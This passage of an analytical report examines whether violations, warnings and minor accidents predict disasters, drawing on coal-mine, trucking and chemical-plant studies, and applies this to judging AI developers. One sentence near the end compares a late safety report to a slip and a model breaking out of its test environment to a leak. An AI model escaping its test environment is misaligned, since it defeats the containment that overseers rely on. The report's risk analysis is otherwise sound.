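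Upper Big Branch stood out most for the severity of its violations. In 2009 it received 48 orders for "unwarrantable failure," which MSHA uses for violations that involve more than ordinary negligence. Ruby Energy received 15. The Department of Justice compared Upper Big Branch with 31 underground mines that each produced over 5 million tons of coal between January 2008 and early April 2010. Upper Big Branch produced 2 million tons and received 59 of these orders. The 31 larger mines together received 68, with nearly 60 times as many working hours.

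However, the Department listed only large mines with fewer than ten orders, so any large mine with a record like Upper Big Branch's would be missing from the list. The comparison shows that large mines can operate with few such orders, but not how unusual Upper Big Branch was.

People also died at mines with few orders. MSHA's *Fatality Alerts and Fatal Investigation Reports* (2008) and its lists of coal-mining deaths for 2009, 2010 and 2011 together include deaths at nine of the 31 mines. Three of those nine had received no orders in the Department's comparison.

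### The mines that received the same warning

In December 2007, MSHA warned 20 mining operations, including Upper Big Branch, about a "potential pattern of violations." According to MSHA's *Significant safety improvements following warning notices to mine operators* (2007), a mine could avoid sanctions by cutting its rate of serious violations within 90 days, either by 30% or to below the national average. If it failed, MSHA could order miners out of any area where it found another serious violation.

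These warnings are useful evidence because MSHA chose the mines for their lapses, before anyone knew which would have a disaster. Nineteen of the 20 were coal operations. The table combines their violation rates from International Longwall News with MSHA's lists of deaths.

| Operator | Serious violations per inspector hour (national average = 100%) | Deaths, 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Manalapan | 399% | 1 |
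| Bledsoe | 297% | 1 |
| Independence | 191% | 1 |
| Performance (Upper Big Branch) | 187% | 29 |
| National Coal | 165% | 1 |
| Double Bonus | 163% | 1 |
| McElroy | 158% | 1 |
| The other 12 operators | 166% to 582% | 0 |

Some operators ran several mines, so a few of these deaths may have occurred at mines that had not received the warning. Even counting all these deaths, only one of the 19 operators had a disaster, and 12 had no deaths. Of the 11 operators with higher rates of serious violations than Performance Coal, three had one death each and eight had none.

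Seven of the 19 operators (37%) had a death, compared with 29% of the Justice Department's 31 mines with few orders. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. The percentages also don't account for hours worked. Those 31 mines averaged nearly twice as many working hours as Upper Big Branch, so if most of the warned mines were small, their death rate per hour could have been much higher.

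Including the other rounds of screening doesn't settle whether these warnings predict disasters. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010), MSHA sent 68 warnings after its screenings from 2007 through 2009. Upper Big Branch appears to be the only recipient that later had a disaster, which would make the predictive value of a warning about 1.5%. MSHA's *Mine Disaster Investigations Since 2000* also includes Crandall Canyon in Utah, where a violent burst of coal killed six miners in August 2007. MSHA had sent its first eight warnings two months earlier, but none to that mine.

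A predictive value of 1.5% could still be far above the disaster rate at mines that received no warning. But Upper Big Branch was the only warned mine to have a disaster, so any estimate of the relative risk depends entirely on that explosion. Without it, the estimate would have been zero.

The warnings also prompted mines to improve. MSHA (2008) reported that all 20 operations warned in December 2007 reduced their serious violations, by an average of 65% within 90 days. MSHA told the Senate HELP Committee (2010) that Upper Big Branch avoided sanctions this way, but that its violations rose sharply again in 2009. A computer error then kept the mine off the next list, according to the Inspector General's report. If the improvements prevented accidents at other mines, those mines' later records make the original lapses look less dangerous than they were.

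Mines without a warning are also a poor comparison group, because some had equally bad records. MSHA dropped ten coal mines from its lists because it lacked the staff to monitor them. According to Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee, another 32 coal operations escaped the last screening before the explosion only because they were still contesting citations. If lapses do raise the risk of a disaster, counting these mines as unwarned would make the effect look smaller.

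At least six of the 19 operators received another warning between 2010 and 2012, though sometimes for a different mine. MSHA's *Mines Having Received PPOV or POV Notifications* (2012) lists five of them. The sixth was Independence, whose Justice No. 1 mine received a warning after audits uncovered unreported accidents, according to MSHA's *2 West Virginia coal mines formerly owned by Massey Energy receive PPOV* (2011). This may mean that poor safety records tend to persist, but testing that would require knowing how often other operators received warnings.

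### How much a survey can rule out

A survey of lapses can set an upper limit on how well they could predict disasters, but it can't show whether they do unless someone also records what happened next. Suppose 80% of the firms that don't have a disaster have a particular lapse. Even if every firm that has a disaster had the lapse beforehand, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 80, or 1.25. Learning that a firm has the lapse would then raise a 1% risk of disaster to at most about 1.25%.

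Ordinary safety citations in mining are probably like this. ISHN's *Mining fatalities fall to all time low in 2009* reports that MSHA assessed 173,000 penalties across American mining that year and that 34 miners died, or about 5,000 penalties per death. If nearly every mine has citations, simply having one is almost no help in predicting which mine will have a disaster, as in world A of the imaginary 1,000-firm industry.

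The likelihood ratio can be higher for rarer lapses. If only 5% of firms without disasters have willful violations, the ratio could be as high as 20, but it could also be 1 if 5% of firms with disasters have them too. The severe violations at Toledo and Upper Big Branch could therefore be stronger predictors than ordinary citations, but we can't determine from inspections alone where in that range the ratio falls. Studies that record violations at many mines and then count the injuries that follow can narrow the range.

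## Follow-up studies: do recorded violations predict later accidents?

A follow-up study records lapses first and then counts accidents among all the firms. It can therefore compare firms with lapses to firms with cleaner records over the same period.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran a study of this kind on carriers, the companies that operate large trucks and buses. These vehicles had about 125,000 crashes a year from 2009 to 2012, so the results don't depend on a single event, unlike the results for the coal mines that received warnings before the Upper Big Branch explosion.

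### The 2014 study of trucks and buses

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) scores carriers to decide which ones to investigate. Inspectors stop vehicles at the roadside and record violations, which FMCSA sorts into six categories, such as unsafe driving and vehicle maintenance. Each violation has a severity weight from 1 (illegal parking) to 10 (reckless driving). FMCSA then calculates each carrier's violation rate and ranks the carrier against similar ones. A seventh category ranks carriers by their past crashes. FMCSA labels a carrier "high risk" if it ranks badly enough in several categories.

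GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) recalculated these scores for 314,757 carriers, using their violations and crashes from the two years up to December 2009. It then counted the same carriers' crashes over the next 18 months.

FMCSA's method flagged 7,201 carriers as high risk, and 39% of them had at least one crash. As a group, the flagged carriers had 8.38 crashes per 100 vehicles, about 2.5 times the overall rate of 3.4. Even so, they accounted for only 10.5% of all crashes.

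A bad record therefore predicted crashes, but only modestly. Trucking is much closer to the imaginary world A, where lapses did not predict disasters, than to world B, where firms with lapses had 74 times the disaster rate of other firms.

The strength of the link also depends on which carriers we use as the comparison set, as GAO's figures show:

| Carriers | Number | Average vehicles | Share that crashed | Crashes per 100 vehicles |
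|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 7,201 | 21 | 39% | 8.4 |
| Scored but not flagged | 82,011 | 31 | 32% | 3.6 |
| No score | 225,545 | 4 | At most 8% | 2.0 |

Flagged carriers were only slightly more likely to crash than other carriers with scores (39% against 32%). They were at least five times as likely to crash as carriers without scores, most of which had too few inspections or violations for FMCSA to rank them. Both comparisons are misleading because a carrier with more vehicles has more chances to crash. The likelihood ratio of a high-risk flag is about 1.35 among carriers with scores, but somewhere between 4 and 6 among all carriers. (GAO did not report how many of the carriers without scores crashed, so only a range is possible.)

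Dividing crashes by the number of vehicles gives a fairer comparison, but it does not account for how much each vehicle is driven. A truck that is on the road every day has more chances to crash than one that mostly sits in a yard, and inspectors have more chances to stop it. More than half of the carriers did not report their mileage, so some of the higher crash rate among flagged carriers could reflect more driving.

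Other features of the study could have made the link look weaker. FMCSA sent over 50,000 warning letters in fiscal years 2010 and 2011, which overlapped with the 18 months when GAO was counting crashes. If the letters worked, some dangerous carriers improved before they could crash. The study also had a small survivorship bias, because GAO included only carriers that had vehicles in both periods. A carrier that closed after a terrible first two years would be missing.

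### Which violations predicted crashes

The high-risk label combines violations with past crashes, so it can't tell us how much violations predict on their own. GAO also compared crash rates within each category:

| Category | Crashes per 100 vehicles, carriers above FMCSA's threshold | Carriers below it |
|---|---|---|
| Past crashes | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Unsafe driving | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Driving hours and fatigue | 6.6 | 3.6 |
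| Vehicle maintenance | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Hazardous materials | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Drugs and alcohol | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Driver fitness | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Carriers with many unsafe-driving violations had about twice the crash rate of other carriers, but those with many driver-fitness violations had a lower crash rate than others. Driver-fitness violations involve drivers who lack the right training, license or medical papers, and include failing to carry a medical certificate. The result for drugs and alcohol may be a fluke, since it is based on 133 crashes and reversed when GAO changed the scoring method. The driver-fitness result did not reverse, and two outside studies that GAO reviewed found the same pattern.

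This is a problem for anyone who adds up a firm's lapses without considering what kind they were. Speeding is dangerous driving, so carriers whose drivers speed unsurprisingly have more crashes. Missing paperwork is much less directly connected to crashes, and on this evidence it may not help predict them at all.

GAO then looked at about 750 individual regulations and set aside 593 because fewer than 1% of carriers had broken them in two years. It tested the remaining 160 or so in 24 statistical models, which differed in how they measured crashes and violations and in whether they included small carriers. Only 13 regulations had a fairly consistent link with crashes in at least half of the models. Two, the rules against speeding and driving without a seat belt, had a substantial and reliable link in all 24.

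Driving without a seat belt predicts truck crashes but doesn't cause them. Drivers who ignore the rule may also take other risks, or work for companies that tolerate risk-taking.

The 593 rarely broken regulations may include some excellent predictors, but GAO had too little data to test them reliably. One of its samples contained about 3,900 carriers with more than 20 vehicles. If 1% of them had broken a regulation, GAO would have had only about 39 carriers to use in estimating the effect of that violation, while also accounting for more than a hundred others. Serious violations are often rare, so the ones people worry about most can be the hardest to study.

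Even the more common violations added little to what GAO could predict without them. Its simplest model used only a carrier's size, its types of truck and whether it had crashed in the first two years. GAO measured how often each model assigned a higher risk to a carrier that crashed than to one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second sample of carriers, the simple model was right about 75% of the time, and adding violations raised that to 77%. Among carriers with more than 20 vehicles, violations raised it from 80% to 82% or 83%.

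Someone who already knows a carrier's size and whether it has crashed before would gain little from also knowing its violations. This doesn't show that violations are irrelevant, because a carrier's past crashes may already reveal most of what its violations would. Violations could be more useful in an industry too young to have much of an accident record.

### Why a few inspections can mislead

FMCSA's scores are unreliable mainly because so many carriers are small. About two-thirds of the carriers in GAO's study had fewer than four vehicles, and those with one vehicle averaged four inspections in two years. One extra violation can raise the violation rate of a carrier with five inspections 20 times as much as that of a carrier with 100 inspections.

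Suppose every carrier is equally careful, and inspectors find a violation in 20% of inspections. After three inspections, about half of the carriers will have no violations, and about a tenth will have violations in at least two. A ranking based on these records would place the first group among the safest carriers and the second among the most dangerous, although all are equally careful. After 50 inspections, nearly all of the carriers would have violation rates between 9% and 31%.

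GAO found this pattern in the real scores. In the driving-hours category, 91% of scored carriers with three or four inspections were above FMCSA's threshold for intervention, compared with 32% of those with more than 2,000. In the unsafe-driving category, 96% of scored carriers with one vehicle were above the threshold, compared with 10% of those with 51 to 100.

FMCSA answered that small carriers with high scores have already shown a pattern of risky behavior, because it gives a small carrier a usable score only after inspectors have found several violations. This is reasonable, and these carriers probably are worse than average. But a carrier with one truck could have two inspections with unsafe-driving violations and no usable score, then go straight to the priority list after a third. The carriers that make this jump include some that are dangerous and some that were only unlucky.

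Statisticians often correct for small samples by mixing a firm's own record with the average for all firms. GAO gives an example of a carrier with five crashes. If it has only one vehicle, its raw rate is five crashes per vehicle, which would be a ridiculous forecast for most companies. GAO's corrected figures are roughly what you would get by adding 16 imaginary vehicles to the carrier's fleet, with 0.8 crashes between them:

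- With one vehicle, the estimate is (5 + 0.8) ÷ (1 + 16), or about a third of a crash per vehicle.
- With 100 vehicles, it is (5 + 0.8) ÷ (100 + 16), or 0.05, the same as the raw rate.

The correction makes the estimates less extreme, but it can't supply the missing information. For the carrier with one vehicle, GAO's 90% range still runs from about 0.15 to 0.59 crashes per vehicle. Violations also remained weak predictors in the GAO models that used corrected rates.

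### Testing the auditors' alternative

GAO suggested that FMCSA could do better by scoring only carriers with more data. To illustrate, it recalculated the scores using only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category. The share of flagged carriers that later crashed rose from 39% to 67%.

That looks like a large improvement, but the rest of GAO's data suggests that much of it came from flagging bigger companies.

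| | FMCSA's method | GAO's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers flagged as high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Average vehicles per flagged carrier | 21 | 46 |
| Flagged carriers that crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Share of all crashes | 10.5% | 19.1% |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, flagged carriers | 8.38 | 8.25 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles, all other carriers | 3.15 | 2.96 |

The carriers flagged under GAO's alternative had, on average, more than twice as many vehicles as those flagged under the original method, and almost the same crash rate per vehicle. Their crash rate was 2.8 times that of all other carriers, compared with 2.7 times under the original method.

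A carrier's size strongly affects how likely it is to have at least one crash. If crashes happen at random at a rate of 8.3 per 100 vehicles, a carrier with one vehicle has about an 8% chance of at least one crash, while a carrier with 20 equally dangerous vehicles has about an 81% chance. If the new method selects larger carriers than the old one, a higher share of them will therefore crash, even if it is no better at finding dangerous trucks.

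Choosing carriers by size alone, without any violation data, would have produced a list with more crashes than GAO's alternative did. The 271 carriers with more than 1,000 vehicles had 26,091 crashes in total, compared with 22,961 among the 6,007 carriers that GAO's alternative flagged. But the large carriers had many crashes because they had many vehicles. Their rate of about 2.5 crashes per 100 vehicles was below average.

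GAO's alternative could still help FMCSA. An investigator who can visit only a few thousand companies may prevent more crashes by going to the larger ones, and GAO noted that exposure is a large part of overall risk. But the increase from 39% to 67% is poor evidence that the alternative is better at telling careful companies from careless ones, since predictive value can rise a great deal just because the flagged companies are bigger.

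### The regulator's reply

FMCSA objected that GAO had judged the scores by the wrong standard. *FMCSA Counters GAO Critique of Safety Program* (Patton, 2014) reports that enforcement director Joe DeLorenzo said the system was designed to find groups of carriers with higher crash rates, not to predict an individual company's crashes. In FMCSA's own test, the high-risk group's crash rate was more than twice the national average. DeLorenzo also said, "We don't want to wait until there is a crash" (*FMCSA Criticizes GAO Study on CSA*, Transport Topics).

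GAO's results support much of this reply. A dangerous carrier with one truck will probably get through 18 months without a crash, so it would be wrong to treat every flagged carrier that didn't crash as a mistake. Even with perfect knowledge of the risk, regulators would flag some carriers that then didn't crash. About half of carriers with 20 vehicles would avoid a crash for 18 months at the overall crash rate, compared with about a fifth at the high-risk group's rate. The high-risk group is clearly more dangerous, but whether a single carrier crashed doesn't reliably show which group it belonged to.

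DeLorenzo also complained that requiring 20 inspections would leave only 10% of the industry with scores. In GAO's data, though, the few carriers that met the stricter standard had most of the crashes. They were 14% of carriers and had 78% of the crashes, compared with 28% of carriers and 86% of the crashes under FMCSA's method.

GAO's case was stronger on how well the scores predict crashes at individual companies. It reviewed earlier studies by Wells Fargo Securities and by James Gimpel of the University of Maryland. A trucking group had commissioned Gimpel's study while it was suing FMCSA. In most of the tests in these studies, the scores explained from almost none to 7% of the variation in carriers' crash rates. FMCSA responded to the Wells Fargo study by comparing groups of carriers. Those over certain thresholds had at least three times the crash rate of those over none. These results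 can both be correct, because averaging over hundreds of carriers removes most of the luck that affects each one.

So whether the scores are good enough depends on how people use them. A warning letter costs little and does little harm if it goes to a carrier that would never have crashed. But the Department of Defense also used the scores in choosing companies to carry hazardous munitions, and insurers and freight customers used them to judge individual carriers. Deciding whether to trust an AI developer based on its lapses is also a judgment about a single company, so the weak results for individual carriers are more relevant to that decision than the stronger results for groups.

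GAO confirmed in 2020 that FMCSA had withdrawn a proposed rule that would have used safety scores to help decide whether carriers were fit to operate. In November 2024, FMCSA said it would go ahead with changes to the scores themselves, including simpler severity weights and more emphasis on recent violations (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2024). It had proposed replacing the 1-to-10 weights with weights of 1 or 2. But FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) still used the old categories, and in June 2026 the agency told GAO that it aimed to introduce the new method by September 30, 2027.

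### Forecasting injuries at mines

Mining has better data than trucking for this kind of study. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and mines must report all their injuries. In *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements* (2012), Morantz, Glickman and colleagues used these records to test whether the mining regulator, MSHA, could forecast which mines would have the most injuries.

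The researchers began with about 300 possible predictors, including violations, penalties, past injuries and the type of mine. An algorithm repeatedly split the mines into groups with different injury rates, and the researchers kept the 20 to 30 predictors that produced the most useful splits. They then built a model in which the importance of each predictor could change gradually, for example because of a new law or mining technique. They fitted it to data from 1983 onward but held back the last quarter of 2010 for testing.

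The researchers ranked mines by predicted injury rate and by predicted number of injuries, then compared both rankings with a simple forecast that each mine would repeat its average from the previous four quarters. That forecast is much harder to beat than random guessing, because a mine with many injuries last year will often have many this year.

The model that predicted the number of injuries usually beat the simple forecast. When it flagged between 75 and 1,200 coal mines, it was always better at identifying mines that would report an injury. The model that predicted injury rates beat the simple forecast less consistently, mostly when it flagged no more than a few hundred mines. As with trucks, it was easier to predict where most accidents would happen than where the risk per worker was highest. The researchers warned that targeting the number of injuries would probably send inspectors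 mostly to large mines, even if workers at small ones faced higher risks.

These results suggest that a mine's records contain useful information beyond its recent injuries. They don't show how much of that information comes from violations, because the model also used many other facts about each mine. The forecast may also look more accurate than it would be in practice, because the model used data from the same quarter it was forecasting, and MSHA would not have had all of that data in advance.

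In a separate, preliminary analysis, Morantz and colleagues looked at violations more directly. They compared injury rates with the number of "significant and substantial" violations, MSHA's term for its more serious ones, after adjusting for inspection time. To their surprise, the link was strongest among small mines. Because the violations and injuries came from the same period, the analysis can't show whether the violations came first.

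Their adjustment for inspection time was also incomplete. They divided the logarithm of one plus the number of violations by the logarithm of one plus the number of inspection hours. A mine with one violation in 10 hours scores 0.29, while a mine with 10 violations in 100 hours scores 0.52, although both have one violation per 10 hours. Mines that received longer inspections could therefore look less compliant than they were. The researchers got similar results with other measures, which is somewhat reassuring.

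Fewer violations did not always mean fewer injuries, either. Compliance generally improved as coal mines aged, but serious injuries at medium-sized underground coal mines never showed a lasting decline. The researchers could not explain this. Harder digging conditions in older mines might have offset the better compliance, or the violations that mines stopped committing might not have been the ones that caused injuries.

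Injury counts can be as unreliable as violation counts. In underground coal mines, Morantz found that unionized mines had 13% to 31% fewer traumatic injuries and 27% to 83% fewer deaths than other mines, but more reported injuries in total. Morantz's explanation was that unionized mines are probably safer and also report more of their minor injuries. This is detection bias again, this time in the accident counts, and it could make the safer mines look more dangerous in a study that counts every reported injury.

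Deaths are much harder to hide, but they were too rare to forecast well. Only 18 of 1,560 coal mines had a death in the last quarter of 2010, and the model that predicted death rates did worse than random guessing. The researchers thought this was probably a statistical fluke, due partly to having so few deaths and only one quarter to test. They suggested that MSHA focus on traumatic injuries, which are common enough to predict and harder to leave out of the records than minor ones. They did not test whether miners were also most likely to die at the mines with the most traumatic injuries.

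## Linked accident records: do frequent small harms predict rare large ones?

Small accidents, like violations, are small failures that might come before a disaster. A minor injury is not always a lapse, since a worker can twist an ankle without anyone breaking a rule. But thousands of sites have to report their injuries, and researchers can link those reports to records of deaths and chemical accidents at the same sites.

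### Heinrich's triangle

The belief that minor injuries predict major ones comes in large part from Herbert Heinrich, who worked on accident prevention at the Travelers Insurance Company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that a company with fewer minor accidents will have proportionally fewer serious ones.

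Nobody seems to have Heinrich's data. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) searched for the original research but could not find it, and found that the book's four editions describe the 330 accidents differently. In the first edition, they all had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person, though Heinrich mentioned no new data. The fourth edition says the study covered over 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents. In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich complained that engineers had almost no useful statistics on what caused accidents.

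The top of the triangle also includes much less serious injuries than most people assume. Heinrich counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, which Manuele says covers nearly any injury that needs more than first aid. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed the triangle, but all 31 were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

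The ratio must also depend on the hazard. By Heinrich's numbers, a construction worker who steps backward into an open shaft on the tenth floor would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping unhurt, which is far too high for such a fall.

### A ratio for an industry or a forecast for a site

People use the accident triangle to make two claims. One is that an industry has a roughly fixed ratio of minor to major accidents. The other is that a site with more minor accidents than similar sites will also have more major ones. Only the second claim would justify judging a firm by its small failures.

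An industry can have a stable ratio of minor injuries to major accidents even if sites with more minor injuries don't have more major accidents. If 50 poultry plants have 2,900 minor injuries and no major accidents each year, and 50 refineries have 100 major accidents and no minor injuries, the overall ratio is 29 to 1 every year, which matches Heinrich's. But all the major accidents happen at the sites with no minor injuries.

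The reverse is also possible, so some popular evidence against the triangle doesn't settle whether minor injuries are a useful warning. Manuele cites insurance data for 1999 to 2003, when American claims for injuries costing under $2,000 fell about five times as much as claims for those over $50,000. According to *Evaluación de la Incidencia de accidentes e incidentes en accidentes graves* (Marshall, 2015), a report on workplace accidents in Chile, non-fatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over 15 years while fatal ones fell by only 25.5%. These trends are good evidence against a fixed ratio, but the firms with the most minor injuries could still have had the most deaths throughout.

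### Injuries and chemical accidents

The panel that reviewed BP's safety after the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery found that the company had reduced personal injuries and had mistaken this for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. We can't tell from this case, or from any other disaster history, how often low injury rates are misleading.

In *Linking OII and RMP data* (2008), Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues tested this using records from 1,086 sites that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires such sites to report their accidents. The researchers matched the sites to injury and illness records that OSHA had collected from 1996 to 2000. They compared the injury rates of sites that had a chemical accident in those years with the rates of sites that didn't.

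| Result of the chemical accident | Sites with such an accident | Their injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year | Rate at other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| Death, evacuation, sheltering, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 in property damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

The sites with chemical accidents had slightly lower injury rates in the first comparison and 24% lower rates in the second. Poultry processors had many injuries but relatively few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants had few injuries and large stocks of such chemicals. The lower rates therefore don't mean that injuries keep a plant safe.

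To adjust for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each site a hazard score. For each chemical, they counted how many times the EPA's reporting threshold would have to double to reach the largest amount the site stored, then added up the results. A site with one chemical at eight times its threshold would score 3, and a site with two such chemicals would score 6. The researchers then used a form of logistic regression that allowed for a curved relationship to estimate how the odds of an accident change with the injury rate among sites with the same hazard score.

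After this adjustment, injury rates had no statistically significant link to either kind of accident. Sites with more than 10 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year may have had higher odds of a chemical accident that injured someone, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.14). Part of that apparent link could come from double counting, since a worker hurt in a chemical accident would normally appear in OSHA's records too.

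Elliott and colleagues concluded that a low injury rate does not indicate a low risk of a chemical accident. They found limited support for the idea that a high injury rate indicates a higher risk. But there were so few accidents that the study could easily have missed a modest link. A rough calculation suggests that it would usually have detected a 40% rise in the odds of an injury-causing accident for every 4.7 extra injuries per 100 workers, but would have missed a 20% rise about two times in three.

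### Injuries and deaths at mines

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) had far more data and a clearer order of events. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Based on how long the mines were active, that is roughly one case per 300 mine-years.

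Their table of results shows how much the size of a mine affects the answer. An odds ratio of 1 means no link.

| One more of these in the previous year | Odds ratio for a death | After adjusting for hours worked and the other types of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
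| Near miss (a reportable event that injured nobody) | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Mines that had a death averaged ten times as many lost-time injuries in the previous year as mines that didn't (5.48 against 0.53). Most of the difference was because their miners worked more hours in total, and per hour worked they had only about twice as many injuries.

After adjusting for size, the link for disabling injuries was real but small. An odds ratio of 1.37 would raise a risk of one in 300 to about one in 220. The two most common types of injury did not improve the prediction. This is a problem for the triangle, because they are the minor injuries that safety managers usually count.

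Yorio and Moore found a clearer triangle when they grouped mines by the total number of workdays lost or restricted because of injuries. Among mines with the same hours worked, those with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days, and no different for those with 1 to 16. But they chose these cutoffs after trying several groupings on the same data, so the pattern might be less clear in a new set of mines.

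They also estimated that about 83 near misses would match the effect of one disabling injury. That estimate is too high because odds ratios multiply. By their unadjusted figures, 25 near misses would be enough (1.08 to the 25th power is about 6.8).

A third study appears to support the triangle much more strongly. Singer, Marshall and Hirmas (2018) used 28 months of records from Chile and found that the proportions of minor, serious and fatal accidents varied only slightly with a firm's accident rate. They concluded that the triangle was valid "for practical purposes". The full project report covers 95,127 firms or branches, which averaged only about four accidents each. Hardly any had a death, so the researchers mixed each firm's record with the average for all firms, as GAO did for small carriers.

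That mixing makes the shares look constant. On average, 0.059% of accidents were fatal. The researchers' formula gives a firm with four minor accidents and no deaths an estimate of 0.056%, whether it is a bakery or a badly run quarry. The study had little chance of finding large differences between firms, so it isn't strong evidence that minor accidents predict deaths.

### Why mines and chemical plants gave different answers

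The mining study measured deaths, most of them in accidents that killed one person, and it counted the 29 deaths at Upper Big Branch as a single event. A chemical release that forces a town to evacuate is a different kind of accident. Injuries at a mine may predict individual deaths better than injuries at a chemical plant predict releases, because many of the same machines cause both injuries and deaths in mines.

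Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, broke down the mining accidents by cause, which makes it possible to check:

| Cause | Share of deaths | Disabling injuries | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 19% | 24% | 11% | Not in top ten |
| Slips and falls | 10% | 3% | 25% | Not in top ten |
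| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 3% | 73% |
| Handling materials | Not in top ten | 46% | 34% | Not in top ten |

Haulage and machinery caused 48% of deaths and 39% of disabling injuries, but only 21% of injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays. This fits the finding that disabling injuries were the best predictor of deaths. But the fit is far from perfect, since nearly half of the disabling injuries came from handling materials, which rarely killed anyone.

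The studies also adjusted for different things. Elliott and colleagues adjusted for how dangerous each plant's chemicals were, which removed a misleading negative link. Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Nearly three-quarters of the near misses were roof falls, which happen in underground mines, while almost half of the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, nearly always from open pits. The link between near misses and deaths may therefore partly reflect the greater danger of underground mining. Comparing underground coal mines only with each other would be more informative.

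Moore and colleagues made a bolder prediction from the mining data, that reducing near misses and minor injuries would also reduce deaths, even without a shared cause, perhaps because the effort would improve a mine's whole safety culture. That could be true, but the study only shows that mines with more of some small accidents had more deaths. It didn't follow mines that had set out to reduce their small accidents. Manuele quotes a 2004 bulletin in which the risk-management company DNV took the opposite view, that managing small incidents well leaves the rate of major accidents unchanged or even slightly higher.

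### Slips, leaks and shared causes

Small failures should help predict large ones if both depend on the same hazard. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives the example of an object on the floor that people trip over. Many people will stumble, a few will get bruises or sprains, and one may break a limb. Counting the stumbles is therefore a sensible way to estimate the risk of a broken limb.

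Small leaks from pressurized equipment can be a similar warning. If a refinery's pipes are corroding faster than anyone replaces them, it may have many small leaks before a large one, and even a small leak can start a fire if the gas reaches a spark. Slips on wet floors have almost nothing to do with the condition of the pipes, but they are so much more common than leaks that they can dominate a plant's safety statistics.

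Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*, describe three incidents from the files of Britain's workplace safety regulator that show how poorly injuries can track this kind of danger:

- At a chemical factory, a worker apparently climbed through an unlocked hatch onto a roof, fell and broke a rib. The same fall could have happened in almost any industry.
- At a whisky distillery, about 2,000 liters of strong alcohol escaped through a broken sight glass, a window for watching the flow. A containment barrier caught the liquid and nobody was hurt, so the leak would not appear in a count of injuries.
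- At a third site, pumps and seals failed and chlorine flowed backward through the water pipes. Two workers went to investigate the alarm without breathing equipment and needed time off work. The company's hazard studies had missed the possibility of backward flow.

The distillery's leak and the chlorine release would be much more useful than the fall for predicting a major accident. It also matters which safeguards failed. The distillery had a weak sight glass but a containment barrier that worked, so its leak is partly reassuring. At the chlorine site, the hazard studies and the workers' response to the alarm both failed, and both would be needed again in a larger release.

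Slips and leaks can also rise together if the same managers neglect both. Clay and colleagues note that badly run organizations tend to manage many things badly, and that decisions about money and staff can affect every kind of safety. This is the best argument for treating an unrelated small failure as a warning. But managers can neglect one risk while controlling another. Elliott and colleagues point out that compensation costs fall quickly when a company prevents injuries, while the savings from preventing a chemical accident are uncertain and may take years to appear. A company that only fixes problems when doing so saves money quickly could have few slips but badly corroded pipes.

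For an AI developer, a late safety report is more like a slip, while a model breaking out of its test environment is more like a leak, because it has got past the kind of barrier that would also have to stop a more dangerous model.

### Sites that report more

Researchers can count only the minor accidents that someone reports, and careful sites may report a larger share of theirs. If a careful mine reported 9 of its 10 minor injuries and a careless mine of the same size reported 6 of its 20, the careless mine would look safer in the records.

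The unionized coal mines that Morantz studied seem to fit this pattern. Moore and colleagues also expected mines to under-report minor events, though probably not deaths or more serious injuries. They didn't test how this affected their results. If every mine left out half of its near misses, the mines would still rank in the same order. But if the safest mines report the most, a real link between small accidents and deaths could disappear from the records or appear reversed.

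This may be another reason disabling injuries predicted deaths better than minor ones did, since it is hard for a mine to hide that a worker lost a hand. It might also help explain why mines with 1 to 16 lost or restricted days were no more dangerous than mines with none. Some of the mines that reported no lost days were presumably very safe, but others may not have reported their injuries.

Leaks that hurt nobody are especially easy to miss. The operator of the site with the chlorine release argued that it wouldn't have had to report the release if the two workers had not been injured. The regulator disagreed, but Clay and colleagues thought the regulator might never have heard about the release without the injuries. The regulator's database held only about 450 reports of dangerous leaks over seven years, while British employers report about 70,000 non-fatal injuries every year.

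## Misconduct records: do past breaches predict later choices?

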